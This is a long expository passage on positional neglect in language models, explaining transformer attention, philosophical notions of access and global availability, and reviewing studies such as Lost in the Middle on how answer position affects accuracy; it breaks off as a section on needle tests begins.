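# Positional neglect in language models as a test of global availability

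## What is being tested when a model overlooks part of its context?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It chooses each token based on the tokens before it, including the user's instructions and documents and the text it has already produced. The stretch of tokens it can draw on is called its context window. In many current systems the window holds hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for a long novel and sometimes several.

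A model shows positional neglect when it uses the same information less often because of where that information appears in the context window. Suppose a letting agent gives a model the forty-page handover file for a house and asks where the fuse box is. The target is the sentence in the file that the model needs for the task, which here is "The fuse box is behind the blue cupboard." The model shows positional neglect if it answers correctly when the target is on page one or page forty but gets the answer wrong more often when the target is on page twenty.

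This matters in practice to anyone who gives long documents to a model. It also matters to researchers who ask whether language models have anything like conscious access, because they have described a model's whole context as available to it in a way that a person's past never is. Someone who has read forty pages has forgotten most of the wording by the end, while the model still has every token. If that description is right, the model should find the sentence about the fuse box as easily on page twenty as anywhere else, and a model that misses it there looks like a counterexample. Whether it is one depends on what "available" means and what the sentence has to be available to.

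### One token through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network that applies the same operations at every token position. Take the token "cupboard" in the handover file. A learned table turns it into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream at that position, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory for the layers. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is there. By the middle of the network, it may also encode that the cupboard is blue and marks the place of a fuse box. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for each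 token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

Each layer has a feedforward part, which processes each position separately, and an attention part, which is the only place where information moves between positions. Everything the word "cupboard" contributes to a later answer therefore has to pass through attention.

Attention works in parallel units, or heads. In each head, three learned matrices turn the residual-stream vector at a position into three shorter vectors, which go by the names query, key and value. The names come from database lookup: a head compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and what it brings back is a mixture of their values. Say the model has reached the question mark in "Where is the fuse box?" A head at that position multiplies its query with the key at each position j, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides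 by a constant. The result is a score, s_j. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

weight on position j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Here k runs over the positions that the head can read. The attention weight is the share of the question mark's attention, between 0 and 1, that goes to position j. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through one more matrix into the residual stream at the question mark. If the head works as hoped, the vector there now encodes something about a blue cupboard.

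For example, with only three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights add up to 1, so a position can gain only at the expense of the others. None of them is zero, because an exponential is always positive, but they fall steeply as the scores drop. A position that scores ten points below another receives about one part in 22,000 of the other's weight, so it makes very little difference to the sum even though it is within the head's reach.

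The formula also has no term for how long ago a token came. A token 100,000 places back with a score of 2 gets the same weight that the previous token would get with a score of 2. Most claims that a model's past is fully open to it rest on this fact. Any preference for one place over another has to come from the scores, the values, or what the rest of the network does with the sum.

The sum in the attention formula doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens. It stays the same if they are shuffled along with their keys and values, so the model needs some encoding of position to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Most models provide this by adjusting queries and keys according to each token's position, so position can affect the attention score.

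The causal mask stops every position from reading later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The vectors at "cupboard" therefore depend only on the text up to and including that word. Since later tokens cannot change these vectors, the model stores the keys and values from earlier positions in the key-value cache, and each new token adds its own entries. To write the tenth word of its answer, the model computes one new query in each head and compares it with the stored keys, without processing the forty pages again.

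Because of the mask, the model computes the vectors for the fuse-box sentence without access to the question if the question comes at the end of the file. It therefore cannot mark that sentence as the one that will matter. The same vectors have to serve whether the user asks about the fuse box, asks about the colour of the furniture, or requests a Welsh translation of the page.

Layers also limit what attention can retrieve. A head in the tenth layer reads keys and values computed from the residual stream entering that layer. If the model only works out at layer thirty that the cupboard marks the fuse box's location, a tenth-layer head at a later position cannot use that result. Gurnee and colleagues include this limit when they say that attention can retrieve any earlier representation, provided the model computed it at an earlier layer.

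### Present, stored, in use

With these parts in hand, the phrase "in the context" turns out to cover three different conditions.

The text may be present, meaning that its tokens are part of the input and no program has cut them off to make the file fit. This depends on the file and the size of the window, so one could check it without running the model.

The model may also have stored vectors that it computed from the text. A standard transformer always has these once it has read the input, but some systems don't. Some models have layers that read only the last few thousand tokens, and some of the software that runs models discards part of the key-value cache to save memory. A sentence can then be in the input even though some or all of the attention heads can't read any vectors computed from it.

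Finally, the content may be shaping the present computation. A counterfactual test is to replace "blue" with "green" in the fuse-box sentence, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The edit has to change something the model does, or would do if someone asked. A change in the network's internal numbers is not enough, since every readable position gets some weight and nearly any edit to the file will shift some of those numbers.

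A model often stores text from its context without that text affecting its output, and this is usually fine. The fuse-box sentence should have almost no effect while the model is writing a polite letter about the deposit. If every sentence in the file affected every word of the letter, the model would be useless. Neglect is the narrower case in which the task calls for content that is in the context, but the output shows no sign of it.

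All three conditions concern text in the prompt, not knowledge stored in the weights, which are the numbers in the learned matrices that training sets and that then stay fixed. A model can say that Paris is the capital of France with an empty context, and can do so again in the next conversation. The information about the fuse box, however, is lost if the file is deleted. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists, observe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, their commentary on the paper by Gurnee and colleagues, that a model's long-term connections do not change as a result of a conversation, and they therefore deny it an episodic memory. Anything specific to the conversation can thus reach the model's output only through the context.

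Knowledge stored in the weights can still spoil an experiment. Fuse boxes are often in hallways, so if the file had put this one in the hallway, a model that had missed the sentence might still have given the right answer. The experimenter would then have wrongly recorded that the model had used the information on page twenty. The target therefore has to be something the model could not have guessed.

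### Poised, broadcast, occurrent

Much of the history of the word "available" in the philosophy of mind goes back to *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995), which argued that the word "consciousness" covers at least two things. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to see red or be in pain. Access consciousness concerns what a state does. A state is access-conscious if, because one is in it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. For example, someone who looks out of the window and sees that it has begun to rain can say so, infer that the washing will get wet, and take an umbrella. Block holds that the three conditions are sufficient together, but that not all of them are necessary. He gives speech the least weight because he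 wants chimpanzees to qualify, though he thinks it is often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

The question of what a language model can use from its context concerns only access. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly take no position on how access relates to experience, and studying positional neglect does not require one.

For Block, information has to do more than influence behaviour to count as accessed. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight: they say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when an experimenter flashes a line there and makes them guess, they can reliably tell whether it was horizontal or vertical. The information influences their guess, but they don't reason from it or act on it unprompted, and Block chooses to define access so that the guess doesn't count. A language model that picks "blue cupboard" from a list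 of four options may likewise have done less than one that answers an open question, or that warns the tenant, without being asked, not to push a wardrobe against the cupboard.

Block also allows that access "comes in various degrees and kinds", and that a content is accessible at a particular time, just as his car is accessible to him now but won't be later, when his wife has it. In another of his examples, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. Block holds that the person experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. Whether or not he is right about the experience, the sound reached the person's ears all morning, and for most of that time the person could not have brought it into the conversation.

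The definition depends mostly on the word "poised", which Block glosses in a note as "ready and waiting". Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains why "disposed" would be too weak. Suppose you see a Tintin book on the floor. You are thereby disposed to do things such as reach for it if you want it, or say that it is there if someone asks. If being disposed were enough, almost any belief, intention or perception would be access-conscious simply by being the state it is. Being poised means being on the verge of doing those things, and merely seeing the book doesn't put you in that position.

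The word ran into trouble from the other side as well. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who is picturing a rainy night in Salisbury while some part of his mind works on philosophy. He could bring the philosophical thoughts to mind at any moment. They look poised, yet it seems wrong to call them conscious. As Stoljar tells it, Block gave up the 1995 definition in the face of this kind of objection and replaced "poised" with "broadcast". Stoljar doubts that this helps, since "broadcast for free use" still describes what could happen to a content. He would keep "poised" and add that the readiness must result from the person's attending to the content. (Attention here is the ordinary activity of a person who concentrates on something. It has only a name in common with the softmax formula.)

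We shouldn't try to settle that dispute with a handover file, but the file illustrates a distinction that philosophers of mind usually draw between occurrent and dispositional contents. An occurrent content is active now, while a dispositional content is stored and would become active given a suitable cue. A minute ago, you knew the name of the street you grew up in but weren't thinking about it, so the knowledge was dispositional. Mentioning the street has probably made it occurrent. Poise falls somewhere between the two, because you must be on the verge of using the name, which is more than having it stored but less than using it.

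The same cases show why a single wrong answer is weak evidence about availability. You may fail to recall the name of the street at one moment and recall it the next, so the evidence for a disposition is how often you succeed. Stoljar makes the related point that the more people attend to what they see, the more likely they normally are to do what they were already disposed to do. If availability has degrees in this way, the natural measure of it in a model is the proportion of trials in which the model uses the target. We can then compare that proportion when the target is on page one and when it is on page twenty.

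The term "broadcast" comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars. In his global workspace theory, the mind contains many specialised processes that run in parallel and largely independently, and a limited store whose contents go out to all of them. When you stand on one leg, your nervous system uses precise information about your balance to correct your ankle several times a second, but that information isn't broadcast, so you can't state it or use it to make plans. If you smell gas, by contrast, you can name the smell, turn off the hob, wonder who was last in the kitchen and remember it tomorrow. Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, connects broadcast to Block's notion of access consciousness. On his account, a person is access-conscious of something when the information about it is broadcast, so that many processes in the brain can use it at once. He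 divides the mind more finely than Block does, treating reasoning, action and speech as each the work of many processes acting together.

A consumer process is any process that uses a content, such as verbal report, inference or the choice of an action. A content is globally available if any of the system's processes can use it, not only one specialised process. Dehaene and Naccache treat global availability as one of two requirements for consciousness in a machine, the other being that the system monitors itself. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, reports that people who think about consciousness often regard the use of information across many domains as one of its central signs. He thought the generality of language models gave limited reason to take seriously the hypothesis that they are conscious, but found no strong evidence for it overall.

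Broadcast is limited in people. Dehaene and Naccache describe the human workspace as a bottleneck, limited to one representation at a time, and give the example of viewers who are busy with another task and fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. The gorilla was in plain view, and the viewers' visual systems processed the light from it to some extent, but the viewers could not report it.

### Two statements of the claim

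Against this background the recent claim about language models stands out. It occurs in two places, in slightly different words.

Gurnee and colleagues study a set of internal representations that they call the J-space, which consists roughly of the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point. They argue that it works in some respects like a global workspace, but they note a difference from the human one. Human working memory is small and loses part of its contents within seconds. The model's workspace at each token position is also limited, to on the order of tens of concepts, "but its access to the past is not", because attention lets the model retrieve representations from earlier in the context without loss. The workspace therefore doesn't need to keep old contents active.

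Dehaene and Naccache go further in their commentary. They list the model's sense of time among the features that set it apart from any animal, and expect it to be very different from ours because all past tokens, even distant ones, are "equally and jointly available to its attention mechanism". They say this in passing, to support the point about time, and neither run nor cite an experiment on it, so one shouldn't read too much into it. Still, the sentence is an unusually clear statement of what many descriptions of transformers take for granted, and experiments can test both "equally" and "jointly".

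The two statements are not equivalent, because unlimited access does not imply equal access. A library may lend any of its books on request but keep the new ones by the door and the old ones in a basement where the staff can't always find them. No book is off limits, but a reader's chances of getting one depend on where it is shelved. Gurnee and colleagues commit themselves to something like unlimited access, while Dehaene and Naccache, if "equally" is taken literally, deny that some contents are harder to access than others.

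An experiment in Block's paper helps to show what "jointly" adds. The psychologist George Sperling flashed a small grid of letters, for example three rows of three, for about 50 milliseconds. People said that they could see all or most of the letters, but they could report only about half. When Sperling played a high, medium or low tone just after the flash to tell them which row to report, they could usually name all the letters in that row but no others. Each row was available, in that the right tone would have let people report it, but the rows were not available together. Block uses the experiment to argue that people experience more than they can access. That claim is contested, but the experiment also shows that each item can be available without all the items being available jointly, which is the distinction that matters here. A model could do well on every single-fact question about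 a file and still fail when the answer needs facts from pages three, nineteen and thirty-six at the same time.

The sentence ends with "to its attention mechanism". Taken narrowly, availability to the attention mechanism is close to a consequence of the formula: in a transformer whose heads all read the full context, each earlier position has a key and a value in the cache, each gets a weight above zero, and no term reduces the weight with age. On that reading the claim concerns only attention, not answers, so no question-answering test could count for or against it. But the narrow reading also adds little to the comparison with human consciousness, where "available" means available for report, reasoning and action. The attention mechanism is closer to the wiring through which consumer processes get their material, and is not itself a consumer process in that sense. The claim bears on global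 availability only if equal availability to attention carries over into equal availability to the processes that answer, infer and act. Experiments on position can test that assumption.

Global availability also has two dimensions that are easily confused. The first is which processes can use a content. The fuse-box sentence, for example, might be available for a direct answer but not as a premise in an inference. Chalmers's remark about many domains concerns this dimension, as does Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a model can track the length of a line of text, in order to break it at the right point, without holding that length in its J-space. The second is which places in the context a content can come from. Most experiments on position vary the place and keep the consumer process fixed, usually as a short verbal answer. They give evidence about whether a model can draw on any part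 of its context, but only indirect evidence about whether everything it draws on reaches every process. Both must be true for everything in the window to be available to all of a model's processing.

### The prediction, and what a fair test holds fixed

Let a(p) be the proportion of trials in which the model uses the target correctly when the target begins at position p. If content is equally available at every position, and equally available content is used equally well, a(p) should be the same for every p. Positional neglect is a lower a(p) at some positions than at others.

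Testing the prediction for joint availability requires two target sentences. For example, "The fuse box is behind the blue cupboard" could appear on one page and "The blue cupboard is in the cellar" on another, with the model asked which room to go to when the lights fail. The answer requires both sentences. If they are jointly available to the model, it should answer equally well whether they are side by side or thirty pages apart.

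The equal-availability theory predicts that if a fact's meaning doesn't depend on its position in the context, its position won't determine whether the model can use it. The theory is compatible with any amount of sensitivity to order when the task is about order. For example, a model has to register order to say which of two complaints the tenant made first.

So a fair test moves the target and keeps everything else as it was, and there is more to keep than one might expect.

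The content has to stay the same, word for word, and moving it must not change its meaning or the right answer. "She then put the papers back in the drawer" means something different after a paragraph about a passport than after one about a will. A sentence can also override an earlier one. If page five puts the fuse box in the porch and page thirty says that it is now behind the cupboard, a model that goes by the later page is reading correctly, and swapping the two pages changes the right answer. The fuse-box sentence is suitable for the test because it means the same on any page and nothing else in the file contradicts it.

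Total length has to stay the same too. A target can be in the middle of a two-page file or a four-hundred-page file, but in the longer file the attention weight is divided among two hundred times as much text. If an experimenter puts the target in the middle by adding pages after it, any drop in accuracy could come from the extra pages.

The text surrounding a target affects performance independently of the target's position. A passage about the electricity meter, the alarm panel and the boiler switch contains several possible wrong answers, unlike a passage about the garden. If the appliance passage is in the middle of the file, the model will do worse on a target there even if position has no effect. Experimenters can avoid this by using the same filler at every position, or by shuffling the filler and averaging the results over many shuffles.

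The question should keep the same wording and position throughout a test. The causal mask lets each position read earlier text but not later text, so the model's vectors for the target can reflect the question only if the question comes first. The two placements are therefore different tasks, and a test with the question first may show much less neglect, or none, without contradicting a result with the question last.

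These tests need two controls. The model should fail when the target is removed. If it still succeeds, it is answering from its weights or from another hint in the file. It should also succeed when given the target without any filler. If it fails, the problem is the task rather than the target's position. The task must also be hard enough that the model doesn't score 100 per cent at every position, because uniformly perfect scores hide differences between positions just as uniformly low ones do.

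Chance can also produce a difference in measured accuracy between positions. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent at each of two positions, and an experimenter asks 100 independent questions at each, the two measured figures will commonly differ by five or six percentage points. With 2,000 questions at each position, the typical difference shrinks to a little over one point. A single failure on page twenty is therefore very weak evidence that the model neglects that position.

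If the total length is constant, moving a target away from the start of the file also moves it closer to the question at the end, so the effects of position and distance from the question are hard to separate. The shape of the results helps a little. If only distance from the question mattered, and nearer were simply better, accuracy would rise steadily as the target moved towards the question. A dip in the middle, with good scores at both ends, would need some further cause. Separating the two effects properly requires varying the total length, so an experimenter can't hold everything else fixed.

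The causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, adds a difficulty that rearranging the text cannot remove. The vectors at "cupboard" draw on a few words when the sentence is on page one, but on nineteen pages of inventory and house rules when the same sentence is on page twenty, so the model stores something different for it. If accuracy drops on page twenty, later positions might be failing to read a good representation of the fuse box, or the representation might have been worse to begin with. We cannot distinguish these explanations from the answers alone.

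## Does a model's accuracy depend on where the answer sits?

The best-known evidence that accuracy depends on the answer's position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Liu, Lin and colleagues gave language models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, exactly one of which contained the answer. They moved that passage to different places in the list, kept the other passages in the same order, and counted how often each model answered correctly. In the notation of the previous section, they measured a(p) at three, five or seven places, depending on the length of the list.

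### One passage among twenty

The 2,655 questions were real Google searches, and human annotators had already found the answer to each one in a Wikipedia paragraph. Each prompt presented the passages first, none longer than 100 tokens, and then the question. A prompt with twenty passages was about 3,000 tokens long, perhaps six pages of print. The wrong passages, or distractors, were hard to dismiss because a search system had picked them as the most relevant passages that didn't contain the answer. A reply counted as correct if it included any of the annotators' accepted answers.

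The appendix to the preprint *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gives the accuracy for each position of the answer. The table shows the results for twenty passages, in per cent. For comparison, it also shows the model's score with no passages and its score with only the passage that contains the answer.

| Model | No passages | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
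| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

In the GPT-3.5-Turbo row, accuracy follows the well-known U-shaped curve. It is high when the answer is in the first passage (primacy), falls to 22 points below its peak when the answer is in the middle, and partly recovers when the answer is in the last passage (recency). If every passage were equally available to the model, accuracy would be the same at every position.

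The effect is weaker in the other rows. LongChat-13B shows mostly primacy, since its score when the answer is in the last passage is barely above its lowest. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct vary by only four or five points, though with 2,655 questions at each position, the dips are probably real.

The most quoted comparison in the paper is between GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy with the answer in the tenth passage, 53.8 per cent, and its accuracy with no passages, 56.1 per cent. The model scored 88.3 per cent when given only the passage containing the answer. The prompt includes an instruction to answer from the search results, nineteen of which are plausible but wrong, so a model that could answer correctly from its weights may instead take an answer from a distractor. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the middle passage contributed nothing. Measuring its contribution would require a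 baseline prompt with all the distractors but without the right passage.

The comparison also holds only for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The other three models scored above their no-passage scores wherever the answer was placed. With thirty passages, MPT-30B-Instruct, the weakest of the three, scored more than 17 points above its no-passage score at its worst position, so reading the passages clearly helped it even when the answer was in the middle.

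A score of 56.1 per cent is also far too high for a control with the target missing. What the model knows from its weights can't have produced the U, because that knowledge doesn't change when a passage moves, but it may well have hidden part of the U. GPT-3.5-Turbo probably got the questions it could answer from memory right more or less wherever the passage was. If so, the average understates how much position mattered for the other questions.

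### Pairs of random identifiers

The second task in the paper prevents the model from relying on prior knowledge. The model gets a list of key-value pairs in which every key and value is a random 128-bit identifier, a meaningless string of letters and digits. The prompt then names one key, and the model has to return the matching value. It can't guess the value, and it only has to find an exact match for the key. The lists had 75, 140 or 300 pairs, with 500 examples at each length, and the longest came to about 15,000 tokens.

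Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at all three lengths. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worse, and were weakest on pairs in the middle of the list. When the pair came first in a list of 140, LongChat-13B tended to write code for looking up the key, which the scoring counted as a failure. A low score at some position can therefore have causes other than a failure to find the content.

Liu and colleagues then put the key both before and after the list, so the model could compare each pair with the key as it processed the list. Every model's accuracy became nearly perfect. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K), a version with a longer context window, got every example right with 300 pairs. Without the early key, the worst score with 300 pairs had been 45.6 per cent.

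The same change, putting the question both before and after the passages, had very little effect on question answering. Accuracy rose slightly when the answer was in the first passage and fell slightly elsewhere. Perhaps this is because the nineteen near misses also fit the question well, so knowing it in advance singles out too many passages, but the experiment doesn't test that. It does show that the two failures are different, because these models could find identifiers in the middle of a list once they knew what to look for, but still did poorly when the answer was in the middle of a set of search results.

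### Other explanations for the U

Several features of the set-up could have produced the curve by themselves, and the paper's appendices deal with most of them.

Search results usually list the best first, so a model might have learned from its training text to trust the top of the list. To test this, the experimenters shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, which suggests that the habit exists, but the U-shaped pattern remained. When they replaced the near-miss distractors with random Wikipedia passages, every model did better overall but still did worse in the middle. Leaving out questions with more than one defensible answer did not change the pattern. GPT-4, tested on a subset of 500 questions, was more accurate overall but showed the same pattern.

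A longer context window didn't help either. The 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored within 0.3 points of each other at all five positions where the answer appeared among twenty passages.

The type and size of the model mattered more, and even in 2023 only some transformers had a U-shaped accuracy curve. MPT-30B had one before instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning had seemed a likely cause of primacy because it often puts the request at the start of the prompt. The gap between the model's best and worst positions was nearly 10 points before tuning and about 4 after it. Among the Llama-2 models, the one with 7 billion parameters (weights) favoured only the end, while those with 13 and 70 billion favoured both ends. The untuned 13-billion model had a gap of 20 points.

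Liu and colleagues also tested two encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network processes the whole input in both directions before another part generates the answer. The accuracy of one of them, Flan-UL2, varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input was no longer than the 2,048-token sequences used in its training. On longer inputs, it was less accurate when the answer was in the middle.

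"Lost in the Middle" calls a human-like curve "perhaps surprising" in language models, because self-attention is "technically equally capable of retrieving any token". Like Dehaene and Naccache's "equally", this describes what the mechanism can do. In the 2023 experiments, at least GPT-3.5-Turbo clearly did not use information equally well from every position.

### When the window fills up

Later studies disagreed about whether the effect existed at all. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that the studies which found a U had mostly used inputs of under 6,000 tokens, whereas a benchmark with inputs of about 100,000 tokens had found none. They suspected that what counts is how full the window is, and so measured length as a fraction:

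relative length = tokens in the input / tokens in the model's context window

They tested six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with context windows of 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, and filled between 6 and 100 per cent of each window. They placed a short story at the start, in the middle or at the end of irrelevant text. Each story was built around a few facts, such as "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie", and came with two yes-or-no questions. The retrieval question was about a stated fact (is Julie younger than Julian?), and the reasoning question required combining facts (is Samantha younger than Julian?). The four datasets had 100 stories each.

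They defined primacy as accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. If both are positive, the depth of the U is their sum; otherwise there is no U and the depth is zero. A model that scores 90, 80 and 95 per cent at the start, middle and end has a primacy of 10, a recency of 15 and a U depth of 25.

The U-shaped curve was deepest when the input took up at most half the window. Beyond that, the advantage of the start collapsed while the advantage of the end held steady, and for retrieval questions the start became worse than the middle. In the fullest windows, accuracy increasingly fell with distance from the end. Llama-3-70B, for instance, did best on reasoning questions when the story was at the end of a full window, less well when it was in the middle, and worst when it was at the start. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark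 with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, had already found something similar using six evenly spaced positions. Its models generally favoured the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better on the middle than on the start.

Varying the input length helps separate the effect of position from that of distance to the question. In shorter inputs, accuracy is higher when the answer is at the start than in the middle, even though the start is farther from the question, so distance can't be the whole explanation. When the input fills the context window, distance alone would predict the order of accuracy Llama-3-70B shows, with the start lowest. So a sentence on page one of the handover file is well placed while the file is short for the model, but it can end up in the worst place if someone appends more pages.

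The evidence that the curve changes shape is stronger than the evidence that it does so when the window is half full. Twenty passages filled about 72 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window and 18 per cent of the window in the longer version, yet both versions had the same curve and were much more accurate when the answer was near the start. On the relative-length account, the 4,000-token version should have lost that advantage. The two may have been nearly the same network with different input limits, in which case the advertised window is the wrong length to measure against.

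Veseli and colleagues also found that Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82 per cent of the reasoning questions correctly when it had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 38 per cent when it had not. Among stories with successful retrieval, position affected reasoning much less, and for Mistral-Small-24B hardly at all. Some of those successes must be lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Still, position seems to affect mainly whether a model retrieves a fact, and only slightly how well it can then use it.

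### Wrong passages have positions too

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied how the position of a misleading passage affects retrieval-augmented generation, the common arrangement in which a search system fetches passages and a language model answers from them. They told a model to answer from a passage or reply that it contained no answer. They measured how misleading the passage was by the probability that the model answered anyway. Wrong passages that scored above 0.8 were hard distractors, and those below 0.2 were weak ones.

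Given one right passage and four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 80.8 per cent when the right passage came first, 79.0 when it came second and 82.7 when it came last, so its accuracy followed a very shallow U. A hard distractor placed among weak ones misled the model in 36 to 44 per cent of cases when it was at either end and in 28 to 34 per cent when it was in between. Text in the middle had less influence on the answer, whether it was helpful or harmful.

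In ordinary use the two effects largely cancel. Good search systems rank both the right passages and hard distractors near the top, and over 60 per cent of the questions had at least one hard distractor among the first ten results. Cuconasu and colleagues compared several ways of ordering real search results, including one that put the top-ranked passages in the positions each model favours. With five passages, no ordering differed significantly from a random shuffle, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy stayed between 74.3 and 75.5 per cent. With ten passages, there was one significant difference, of about two percentage points.

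This is good news for people who build such systems, but it is weak evidence against positional neglect. Reordering real search results moves helpful and harmful passages together, so a model can strongly favour some positions with little effect on its average accuracy. The prompts were also short, and the models often didn't need the passages. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92.2 per cent of the questions in one of the three datasets without any. The three smaller models showed stronger position effects on the dataset about obscure subjects, where they knew least, which is what we would expect if knowledge in the weights hides neglect, as it may have done in 2023.

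### Ten words at a time

Position also matters in inputs too short for anything to get lost. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) slid a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so that the same words occupied each of the ten places in turn. They used layer conductance to estimate, at every layer, how much each place contributed to the model's prediction of the next word. This method tracks how the prediction changes as the input goes gradually from blank to the actual text, and divides that change among the vectors at the ten places.

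In GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the last two of the ten places held about 30 to 40 per cent of the total in early layers, compared with 20 per cent if it were spread evenly. Their share rose with depth until the final word held nearly all of the total. The start had a small advantage that faded after the early layers. The profiles were almost identical for stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and a text with its words in random order, so the content of the text can't explain them. With 50-word windows, the middle's share was even lower.

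Whatever earlier words contribute to the prediction has to reach the last position by the final layer. The measurement assigns information to the position that holds it at a given layer, so much of what is assigned to the last word late in the network may have come from the first word several layers before. The rise with depth therefore doesn't show that earlier words are progressively lost. Rahimi and colleagues do show that uneven use of positions doesn't require a long input or a hard question. Their task is predicting the next word, though, for which recent words are usually the most useful.

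### Which newer models still do it

Training can change the accuracy curve. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions whose answers lay in short segments of long texts, to teach it that any position can matter. The drop in accuracy for answers in the middle shrank considerably. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked a Hunyuan base model during further training on long texts. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model gave the right answer less probability when the target was 30 to 80 per cent of the way through, but this weakness also became much smaller with training. Each model therefore needs its own test, because a curve from 2023 is a poor guide to a model from 2026.

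On simple lookups the effect can be absent altogether. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) asked a Claude model for the entry belonging to a particular drug, target and assay, and found no dip in the middle even with 97.5 per cent of the context window full. Claude-1.3 had already been nearly perfect on random identifiers, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. In both tasks the query matches exactly one entry, and a model that gets almost everything right has no room to show a preference. (The next section takes up such tests with planted facts.)

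Harder tasks give mixed results. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark whose models include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that accuracy was lowest in the middle of the document for tasks about words and paragraphs. But most models did best in the middle when the task was to restore a missing sentence, which *MGAL* attributes to their reliance on surface overlaps and connecting words there. A fixed disadvantage for the middle can't explain both results.

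*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test on recent flagship models. Each prompt had a grade-school maths problem either at the end or in the middle, with the length and type of filler held fixed. When the filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, some older models did much worse with the problem in the middle. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96 per cent at the end and 8 per cent in the middle. Of four newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 stayed within four points of their scores at the end, a difference of one or two problems out of the 50 in each condition. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, dropped from 100 to 68 per cent.

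When the filler consisted of maths problems without solutions, accuracy fell in all four newer models, even at 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 100 to 68 per cent and GLM-5.1 from 100 to 64. But this experiment moves the question itself, whereas Liu and colleagues moved a fact and kept the question last. When a prompt contains many unsolved problems, the last one is a reasonable guess at the one to answer. When the filler problems came with solutions, the target was the only one left unsolved, and most of the newer models did fine. The errors also fit this explanation, at least in the five older models, where 76 per cent of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target was in the middle, against 22 per cent when it was at the end. Repeating the problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt brought all nine models back to within four points of their scores with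 the problem only at the end. So a good part of these drops may come from uncertainty about which problem to solve. The experiment also can't show a U-shaped effect, because it never puts the target at the start.

Models can also make errors when a question asks for an item by its position. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 lists of four letters and asked for the second-to-last one. It was wrong 27 per cent of the time, although current models are nearly perfect at finding a fact by its content in far longer inputs. This isn't positional neglect, since the task itself is about order, but it shows that the same item can be easy to retrieve with one kind of cue and hard to retrieve with another.

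Higher accuracy when the answer is near the end of the input is the part of the 2023 finding that has replicated most widely. It appears in all six open models that Veseli and colleagues tested, in most of those in *HELMET*, and in MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The advantage for answers near the start depends on the model and the input length. The six open models show it when the input is short relative to their context window and lose it as the window fills, and the smallest Llama-2 never showed it. The dip in the middle depends on both advantages and on the task, so it doesn't always appear. None of these studies moves a fact between the start, middle and end of an otherwise fixed input on a 2026 GPT, Claude or Gemini flagship. Whether those models still show the U-shaped pattern on tasks harder than a lookup is an open question.

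## How well do current models find planted facts in long contexts?

Researchers usually test whether a model can use a fact deep inside a long text by planting one there and asking for it. This is called a needle test, where the planted sentence is the needle and the rest of the text is the haystack. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with lists of random identifiers.

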